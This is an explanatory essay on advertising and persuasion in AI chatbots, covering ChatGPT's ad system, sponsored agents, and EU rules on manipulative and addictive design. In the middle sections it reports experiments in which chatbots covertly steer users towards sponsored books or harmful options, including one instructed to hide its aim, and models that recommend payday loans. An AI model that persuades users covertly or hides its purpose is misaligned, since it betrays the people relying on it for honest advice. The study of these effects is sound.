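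OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, describes a second-price auction weighted by relevance, so the highest bid doesn't always win. In a typical auction of this kind, software multiplies each bid by a relevance score. If a famous brand bids $5 a click with a score of 0.4, and a small maker of hiking shoes bids $3 with a score of 0.8, the small company wins by 2.4 to 2.0. It pays only the amount it needed to bid to beat its rival, about $2.50, so it has little reason to bid less than a click is worth to it.

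If the user allows personalisation, the orchestrator also considers earlier conversations. AdExchanger's *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* gives the example of someone who mentions wanting to hike in Yosemite. Days later, when suitable shoes go on sale, she might see an advertisement for them while asking how to rewrite a work email. Someone who asks how to format a résumé might see an advertisement for a graphic design service.

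The résumé writer was shown an advertisement although he hadn't said he wanted to buy anything, so the system responds to more than requests for products. On the informative view of advertising, he has learned about a service that could help him. A critic would say he was content with a plain résumé until OpenAI sold his attention to a design company. Knowing how the system picked the advertisement doesn't settle which description is right.

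OpenAI says it keeps advertisements away from sensitive topics, including health, mental health and politics. AdExchanger reports that OpenAI trains its models to distinguish people discussing their own mental health, who should see no advertisements, from people learning about mental illness in general, who might. This distinction is hard to draw because someone who is depressed may well begin by asking a general question about depression.

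### Whether the advertisements work

The business is growing quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported on 31 August that advertising revenue was running at $1 billion a year, while ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. That is less than a dollar a year per user, although some users had ad-free plans or lived in countries that didn't have advertisements yet.

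Revenue measures what advertisers are willing to pay, not how much the advertisements change what people buy. OpenAI cites an online shop whose sales from its campaigns were three times what it spent on them, but doesn't say how many of those customers would have bought anyway. It also cites a partner that found more than 80% of the traffic from its advertisements came from new customers. That is more encouraging for advertisers, because eBay's search advertisements worked on new and occasional customers and were mostly wasted on regular ones. But the figure comes from one partner, and OpenAI chose which examples to publish. Shamsul Chowdhury, an advertising executive quoted in Digiday's *OpenAI's next ChatGPT ad format*, says the returns mostly haven't materialized so far.

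In a proper test, researchers would randomly withhold advertisements from some users who would otherwise have seen them, then compare what the two groups bought. To measure desire, they would also have to ask people in both groups, including those who never clicked an advertisement, what they wanted.

### Whether advertising changes the answers

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. AdExchanger reports that the orchestrator works separately from the system that writes the answers. Benji Shomair, OpenAI's vice-president of monetization, says in AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* that the company puts users' trust first, value to users second and value to advertisers last. He admits that advertisers have probably never had access to such an intimate setting. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep its promise, because people who stop trusting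 the answers may stop asking ChatGPT what to buy.

Users can see whether an advertisement is labelled, but not whether a company has adjusted an answer. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes this objection and points out that people outside OpenAI have no access to the training that might favour one product over another. This is a good reason to want outside checks, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has broken its promise.

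Separating the two systems would stop an advertiser's bid from influencing an individual answer, but a company could still tilt its answers indirectly. If it tested several versions of an assistant and kept the one that earned the most from advertising, it might end up with one that steers conversations towards shopping, even though no version had ever received an advertisement as input. Krueger and his colleagues' simulated news site shows how repeatedly copying the best performers can have this kind of effect. The danger is hypothetical in OpenAI's case, and the company says it optimises answers for what helps the user most.

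Outside researchers could test part of the promise by asking ChatGPT the same questions in each country before and after advertising arrived there, and counting how often the answers recommended companies that advertise. OpenAI might have updated the model in the meantime, so they would need to compare the results with those from countries that still had no advertising. This comparison is possible because advertising reached different countries at different times.

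Ads in ChatGPT have become less visibly separated from its answers. The first ones appeared in a shaded box with a prominent "sponsored" label at the top. AdExchanger reported that by October the box was gone and a less obvious label sat off to the side. OpenAI told the magazine that people shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad.

### Advertisements that talk back

OpenAI is also testing advertisements that lead to a conversation with a seller's chatbot, which its *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September 2026, calls a Sponsored Agent. A user who clicks a button such as "Chat with us" enters a separate, branded chat inside ChatGPT. Digiday reports that the furniture retailer Wayfair is taking part in the trial. According to CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads*, OpenAI says it labels the agents clearly and keeps them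 separate from ChatGPT's answers and the user's original chat.

A Sponsored Agent resembles a persuading chatbot much more than an advertisement below an answer does. It works for the seller, and it can reply to objections and keep the conversation going. But the user has chosen to talk to it and should know whose agent it is, as she would with a salesman in a Wayfair shop. OpenAI's trial could test whether she remembers this after 20 helpful replies, in an app where she is used to getting impartial advice.

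### Google and Anthropic

Google shows advertisements in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google announced their expansion to ten more countries in October, including India, Australia and Canada. In the United States, sponsored results can now also appear when people ask follow-up questions. Google promises to label them clearly.

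Google's separate Gemini app has had no advertisements, but the company's position changed during 2026. In January an executive said there were "no plans" for them. Android Authority's *Gemini’s clean chat interface may not stay ad-free for long* (2026) reported that by the end of April Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, was open to the idea and said formats that worked in AI Mode could move to Gemini. Dergarabedian's *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (2026) reported on 5 December that Google was preparing advertisements inside Gemini chats, using data from the conversations.

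Anthropic, by contrast, says in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude will remain free of advertising, with no sponsored links beside conversations. The company accepts that advertising helps people discover products and funds free services, but considers it incompatible with an assistant that acts unambiguously in its users' interests.

That position is also good marketing. Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials showed a fitness trainer and a therapist interrupting their advice to sell something. According to figures in AdExchanger, daily downloads of Claude more than tripled between January and mid-February, reaching about 225,000, though the commercials may not explain the whole rise. Shomair called the commercials funny but said they didn't describe ChatGPT, where advertisements are separate from answers. OpenAI's best argument for advertising is that it lets people who can't afford a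 subscription use a better assistant than they could otherwise get for free.

### The e-book experiments

Salvi and colleagues provide the best evidence on what happens when a chatbot favours sponsored products. Their first experiment, in January 2026, compared a search page, a neutral chatbot and a chatbot that tried to persuade users to choose sponsored products. The second, in February, added two more persuading chatbots. One labelled the promoted books "Sponsored", and its users also got a warning that it would promote some books. The other had instructions to hide the promotion.

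The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book and how well they detected the promotion. The researchers asked people who had noticed any steering to name the books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored, or zero for people who hadn't noticed anything. The last column shows how many fewer people kept their book instead of taking a dollar once they knew about the experiment.

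| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Fall in share keeping the book, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | 1.2 |
| Neutral chatbot with sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | 3.2 |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | About 5 |
| Persuading chatbot with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 5.0 |
| Persuading chatbot told to hide its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% | About 5 |

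One book in five was sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first on the search page made no clear difference to how often people chose them, and putting them first in the neutral chatbot made only a small difference. Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a far larger effect than the conversational format.

The chatbots used five leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the researchers found no significant differences between them. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of advertising, but its model evidently still promoted books for someone else.

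### Why the labels did so little

The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels could be due to chance, but the results don't show that the labels were useless. They are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 1. The comparison is also a little less reliable because the two groups came from separate experiments two weeks apart.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw which books were sponsored without realising that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion. That would explain why many people in the labelled group reported no bias despite the warning. A simpler explanation is that they didn't consider openly labelled promotion biased. They may also have had little reason to avoid sponsored books, which were no worse than the others on average.

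The chatbot sometimes used the label to promote a book, presenting sponsorship as a sign that the book was good or especially relevant. A computer had picked the sponsored books at random, so Phillip Nelson's argument that heavy advertising is a sign of quality doesn't apply here.

A chatbot told to hide its persuasion was less effective than one without that instruction. It wrote 29 more words about each sponsored book than about unsponsored ones, compared with 67 more for the other chatbot, and was much less likely to describe unsponsored books flatly. Its users still chose sponsored books about twice as often as they would have by chance. Only 14.6% of them noticed any steering, although about two-thirds of the books they then named were sponsored. People mostly failed to suspect the chatbot, which is harder to fix than failing to identify what it was promoting.

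ChatGPT places a labelled advertisement below an answer written without regard to advertisers, and none of these groups had that arrangement. In the labelled group, the chatbot that gave the advice also sold the books. The results therefore apply more to Sponsored Agents than to ChatGPT's ordinary advertisements. Even the comparison with Sponsored Agents is imperfect, because a Wayfair agent doesn't present itself as a guide to every shop's furniture.

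### What the choice of a book shows about desire

The persuading chatbots changed many people's choices, but there is little sign that they made anyone want a book more. Their users were about as likely as everyone else to keep their book when offered a dollar for it. In a pilot study that offered $2, almost everyone took the money, although the books cost $7.40 on average.

Salvi and colleagues found that the best predictor of a chatbot's success in promoting a sponsored book was adding caveats and warnings to its descriptions of other books. The next best was describing those books flatly, and the third was tailoring its praise of the sponsored book to the reader. A reader who hears that four of five novels are slow or badly reviewed may pick the fifth without wanting it any more than before.

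This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers didn't control which methods a chatbot used in each conversation. A reader's lukewarm reaction to a book might have led the chatbot to give the warnings and the reader to choose a different book. The comparison also can't show whether praise works, because nearly every description of a sponsored book included praise.

The descriptions of sponsored books also scored lower for analytical language than those of other books. Political chatbots seem to persuade mainly by supplying many facts, but there are few facts to give about whether someone will enjoy a thriller. A chatbot selling mortgages might behave more like the political ones.

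Several features of the experiments probably made people easy to steer. The books were free, a bad choice would waste a few evenings at worst, and many people had no firm opinion of the titles they saw. Someone choosing a car would compare prices, ask friends and perhaps take a test drive, which would weaken the chatbot's influence.

Other features of the study may have made the effect smaller than it would be in a real shop. The computer chose the sponsored books at random, whereas an advertiser would try to show each book to people likely to enjoy it. The participants also used the chatbot only once. Someone who had relied on an assistant for a year might trust it more, or might have learned to ignore its shopping advice.

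Researchers can't tell from one session whether a chatbot creates a lasting desire. If it steered someone to her first crime novel and she read crime novels for the next ten years, it would have changed her taste, but an 11-minute experiment would record only one sponsored choice. To find out, researchers could follow readers for several months and see what they bought when no chatbot was advising them.

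### What people thought after learning the truth

Only about a third of the people who used a persuading chatbot had kept their book. That share fell by 5 percentage points after the researchers' explanation, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book changed their minds, while the rest still preferred it to a dollar.

The fall was just as large in the group that had seen labels throughout. Salvi and colleagues think the full explanation told those people something the labels hadn't. They learned that they had been in a study of manipulation by AI, which sounds worse than learning that a shop has sponsored products. Some may have given up the book to show their annoyance, even though they liked it just as much.

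People may also like a chatbot's replies but object when they learn that the replies contain advertisements. *GenAI Advertising*, by Brian Tang, Kang Shin and colleagues, tested a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its replies. The 179 participants used a chatbot with no advertisements, unlabelled ones or labelled ones. They had trouble spotting the advertisements and rated the replies with unlabelled ones higher. Once they learned about the advertisements, they found the practice manipulative and intrusive.

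A company that relied on ratings like these would conclude that people like hidden advertising. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT's advertisements had no effect on its measures of users' trust in the first weeks of its test. This is reassuring about labelled advertisements, but the same measures would be a poor test of hidden ones, because people can't lose trust over something they haven't noticed.

### Steering people towards worse options

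The book experiments were fairly harmless because sponsorship was assigned at random, so a sponsored book was as likely as any other to be good. But companies whose products sell badly on their merits might be among those with the most to gain from a persuasive chatbot.

In *Human Decision-Making Is Susceptible to AI-Driven Manipulation*, Sahand Sabour and colleagues had 233 people discuss financial or emotional decisions, such as what to buy or how to handle a conflict, with an AI system. Some systems were neutral, and others had a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option. In the financial decisions, 62.3% of people moved towards a harmful option after talking to a manipulative system, compared with 35.8% after a neutral one. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%.

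The study measured changes in how people rated their options, which are easier to produce than changes in what they do with their own money. More than a third of people also moved towards a harmful financial option after talking to the neutral system, so the manipulation accounts for only part of the 62.3%. Even so, the difference between the groups suggests that people follow a chatbot's advice even when it is harmful.

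An AI assistant may give users bad advice even when a company hasn't asked it to manipulate them. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington found that some models would recommend sponsored payday loans, which are short-term loans with very high interest. The study didn't measure how many people would take out a loan, but someone who asks about payday loans is often short of money and in a hurry, and may be less able to shop around than a reader choosing a free novel.

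### Advertisements written by AI

AI also affects advertisements that appear outside the assistant's answers. OpenAI's tools for advertisers can suggest text and images based on a company's website. An optional feature rewrites existing headlines and descriptions to suit the user's conversation, according to CNA. A hiking shoe could therefore have one headline for someone worried about blisters and another for someone worried about the cost, without any change to the assistant's answer.

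In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Elyas Meguellati and colleagues compared advertisements written by AI with advertisements written by people. When the advertisements were meant to match people's personalities, 51.1% of choices favoured the AI's version, almost a tie. In a second study, the advertisements used general persuasive techniques, such as appealing to an authority or to what most other people do, and 59.1% of choices favoured the AI's version.

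People can prefer an advertisement and still not buy the product, so the second result doesn't show that AI-written advertisements sell more. The near tie on personality fits the political experiments, where giving a chatbot information about people made it only slightly more persuasive. Rewriting a headline to suit what someone has just said may work better than guessing at their personality, because they have told the system what they are looking for.

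AI makes it very cheap to write new versions of an advertisement, but testing them still takes a lot of people. If a small difference in clicks takes about 80,000 viewers per version to detect, a company with 100 versions would need around 8 million. It could need fewer if it trained a model to predict which versions will do well, as social media companies do with posts. That model would learn from clicks, so it would favour versions that people click on, whether or not they are later glad they bought the product.

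## Which labels, warnings and rules reduce the influence

In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued that people gradually develop "persuasion knowledge", an understanding of what advertisers and salespeople want from them and what tactics they use. This knowledge helps people resist, but only once they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. For example, a customer may enjoy a shop assistant's compliment about a coat, then discount it when she learns that he earns a commission.

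The theory implies that a label helps only if it gives people new information. A badge showing that the assistant works in the shop wouldn't affect the customer, because she already knew that.

### Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this on 1,500 British adults. As in earlier experiments, people rated a policy before and after a chatbot argued for it. The chatbot behaved the same way with everyone, but the researchers randomly varied what people learned about it.

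| What people saw | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| A prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group knew they were talking to a chatbot. Nearly 30% of the group without a label wrongly remembered seeing one. People who learned the chatbot's instructions argued back more and rated it as colder and more manipulative, though they weren't noticeably angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label, so they hadn't left early.

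It is less clear which part of the disclosure worked. Everyone already knew that the chatbot represented a campaign promoting the policy, so they could have guessed it would try to persuade them. The instructions also included an order to hide that aim, which sounds worse than ordinary campaigning. A campaign that had to publish its instructions would probably delete that order beforehand.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a more general warning in two trials with 3,208 Americans. The warning was that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. The chatbots then argued about housing policy in one trial and a range of political questions in the other, opposing the view of any participant who had a clear one.

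The warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. In points, the reduction was only about 2 out of 100, a quarter of the average 8-point shift among people who got no warning. The two calculations combine the trials differently, so 48% is a rough estimate. Telling people which side the chatbot would take added no clear benefit. People's trust in AI in general did not fall significantly, which suggests that the warnings didn't just make them suspicious of everything a chatbot writes.

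Both studies relied mostly on what people said straight after the conversation. Some participants may have changed their minds as much as everyone else but reported a smaller change to avoid looking gullible. A follow-up a month later, or a measure of what people did, would help rule this out.

### Why some warnings fail

Warnings don't always work this well. In the e-book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made little difference to what people chose. People who wrote about political issues with a biased AI system moved towards its position whether or not they had been warned.

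One possible reason is that a warning helps people resist influence only if they already have an opinion to defend. Most participants in the American trials held a view that the chatbot opposed, so the warning gave them a reason to defend it. The e-book readers often had no such view. Someone who writes an essay with an AI system has a different difficulty, because she would have to argue against sentences she has just accepted as her own.

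If this is right, warnings will help more with political arguments than with small purchases. Researchers could test this by giving the same warning to people choosing a novel and people discussing housing.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation outright, whether or not the company discloses it. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

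1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

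There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm.

Nobody has to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The guidelines cover a system that learns manipulative techniques because they earn it higher ratings from people during training. They exempt incidental manipulation, provided the company has taken suitable precautions.

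The table applies the main conditions to three cases. The answers are judgements, since no court has ruled on cases like these.

| Case | Banned technique? | Material distortion? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot promotes sponsored novels and hides its aim | Probably | Probably, for readers who would have chosen another book | No |
| A chatbot's flattery leads a man to open a doomed restaurant | Perhaps, if training taught it to flatter | Only if honest advice would have stopped him | Yes, if he loses his savings |
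| A chatbot covertly argues about economic policy for eight weeks | Probably | Hard to show, because the average effect was tiny | Hard to show for any one user |

The restaurant case is the most serious, but an authority would struggle to show what the man would have done after honest advice, because experiments measure such effects by comparing large groups and he is one person. The guidelines borrow a consumer law test based on how a practice would affect an average consumer. According to the guidelines, this test may not work for personalised manipulation, in which case authorities can consider the effect on a particular individual.

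The ban's harm requirement is another obstacle. The guidelines give the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and could contribute to suicidal behaviour. They acknowledge that psychological harm can build up slowly and is difficult to measure. But they also require a significant effect on each individual, so the ban is a poor fit for the influence that worries Benn and Lazar, which has small effects on many people.

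The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban's threshold is high and partly subjective. Advertising that openly appeals to emotion and gives accurate information falls outside the ban. The ban took effect in February 2025, and the Forum reports that a year later no authority had announced any action under it.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* urged legislators to protect people's preferences as well as their behaviour. The final ban still depends on distorted behaviour, although the guidelines also mention how people form opinions and beliefs. The ban would probably not cover a feed that gradually gave someone a taste for sensational news, unless that taste led to a seriously harmful decision.

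*Prohibited AI practices*, from the European Audiovisual Observatory, describes a much simpler ban in European broadcasting law on subliminal techniques in advertising. A regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone suffered harm. But advertisers have little reason to use these techniques.

### Labels for AI and for advertising

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Breaking the transparency rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The rules are meant partly to reduce manipulation (Society for Computers & Law, *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations*, 2026).

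The British experiment suggests that labeling a chatbot as AI won't make it less persuasive when people already know what they are talking to. The label may matter more on the phone or on social media, where an AI system can pass for a person. People may also want the label for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as deciding whether to confide in the system.

The EU's rules on political advertising are closer to the disclosure that worked. Advertisements must be labelled as political and include the sponsor's name. If the advertiser used personal data to target people, the advertisement must also include an explanation of how. These rules don't govern chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think they are a better model than a label that only identifies AI.

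Rules on disguised advertising also require companies to reveal a motive. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law, can treat an advertisement as deceptive if people can't tell that it is one, even if its claims about the product are true. The commission expects people who endorse a product to disclose payments, gifts and other connections that might affect how much others trust the endorsement. EU law bans companies from disguising paid promotion as editorial content or hiding that someone paid for a place in search results.

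A company whose assistant secretly favoured a sponsor's running shoes would therefore probably break the law in both places. A regulator would mainly have to show that the company took money and didn't make this clear, which is much easier than proving how the promotion affected a buyer's thinking. But once the company has clearly labelled the promotion, it can have the assistant promote the shoes as heavily as it wants, provided it doesn't mislead people in other ways.

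### European action on addictive design

The EU is also trying to change how feeds work. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The Commission argued that endless scrolling could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. In July the Commission made similar findings about endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram.

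In November the Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to rank videos and rely more on what users say they want, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). This change would meet Narayanan's objection to viewing time, but it wouldn't rule out preference shifts, which can also affect what users say they want. TikTok can still contest the Commission's findings, and faces a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if the Commission confirms them.

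On 11 November the Commission proposed a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act. It and the KIDS Act, a proposal from September on protecting children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative rules, according to Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*. The National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* lists what users of a service that encourages compulsive or excessive use could switch off:

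- autoplay and content that continues without a pause
- notifications unrelated to the user's own activity
- rewards for returning at set intervals, such as daily streaks
- features that simulate a personal relationship

The rule would apply if a company intended its design to encourage such use or could reasonably have foreseen that it would. The proposal doesn't define "compulsive" or "excessive", but a company that refined a feature because it raised time spent in A/B tests could hardly argue that it hadn't foreseen the effect. Regulators also wouldn't need to show that a breach had distorted anyone's decision, which removes one of the main difficulties with the AI Act's ban.

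Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposed Act treats continuing to use a service as a consumer decision. Consumer law can then protect a woman who scrolls for an extra hour, even if she buys nothing. The Commission also counts the value of lost time in its estimate that the measures would save consumers €13.7 billion a year, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026).

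Critics object that addictive features would stay on until users turned them off. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, argues in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* that this makes users responsible when the design undermines their choices. Her group wants these features off by default.

People used social media less when researchers invited them to set their own time limits, so a switch for turning off features such as autoplay can help. But the researchers gave participants the tool directly, whereas a company could hide the switch in a menu. Having these features off by default would reach people who never open that menu, and anyone who enjoys autoplay could still turn it on.

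The proposal would also ban advertisers from using profiles to target people they know to be minors, and from using sensitive data such as health information to target anyone. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the proposal leaves that ban out, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the law, which would apply a year after it enters into force.

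### What AI companies promise

AI companies' safety frameworks list dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards they would require. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included persuasion. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion and limited the framework to severe harms that would be sudden or irreversible. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

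Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale.

Evidence that most of a chatbot's effect on opinions wears off within months gives OpenAI's approach some support. But an election result stands even if voters later change their minds. Both companies have signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to assess the risk of harmful manipulation from their most advanced models. So OpenAI has to consider that risk in Europe, whatever its own framework covers.

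Rules that apply only to severe harm are unlikely to affect everyday commercial influence. An assistant that steered millions of people towards slightly worse shoes would do each of them very little harm. Consumer law is better suited to that problem because it can cover how a company uses a model, even if the model's abilities are unremarkable.

### Useful persuasion and repeated warnings

Measures that weaken persuasion can also weaken good advice. Chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, and a health service might use one to encourage vaccination. If the service had to display the chatbot's instructions, the effect might be halved. The service might also lose goodwill, since people who saw the instructions in the British experiment found the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured tougher penalties for it. Orchinik and Rand accept that researchers still need to find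 out how their warning affects beneficial persuasion.

A ban on persuasive political chatbots would silence honest arguments as well as misleading ones, and in the United States it would probably conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. Requiring accuracy would do less damage to honest persuasion, and it worked well against conspiracy theories in the experiments by Costello and his colleagues. A chatbot could still present only the true facts that favour one side, but campaigners have always done that. A disclosure rule would leave the campaign free to make its case.

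Disclosure depends on the organisation behind a chatbot telling the truth about the chatbot's instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit. A foreign propaganda operation would ignore the rule, but a large company with assets in Europe would have more to lose by breaking it.

Disclosures may also become less effective as people get used to them. Participants in these experiments had one conversation each, but someone who uses an assistant every day might soon dismiss a warning as automatically as a cookie notice. If every conversation carried a warning, she also couldn't use it to identify which chatbots had been instructed to persuade her. Showing the warning only for those chatbots should keep it informative for longer. Researchers could test this over several months by giving some people a warning in every conversation and others a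 warning only when the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them.
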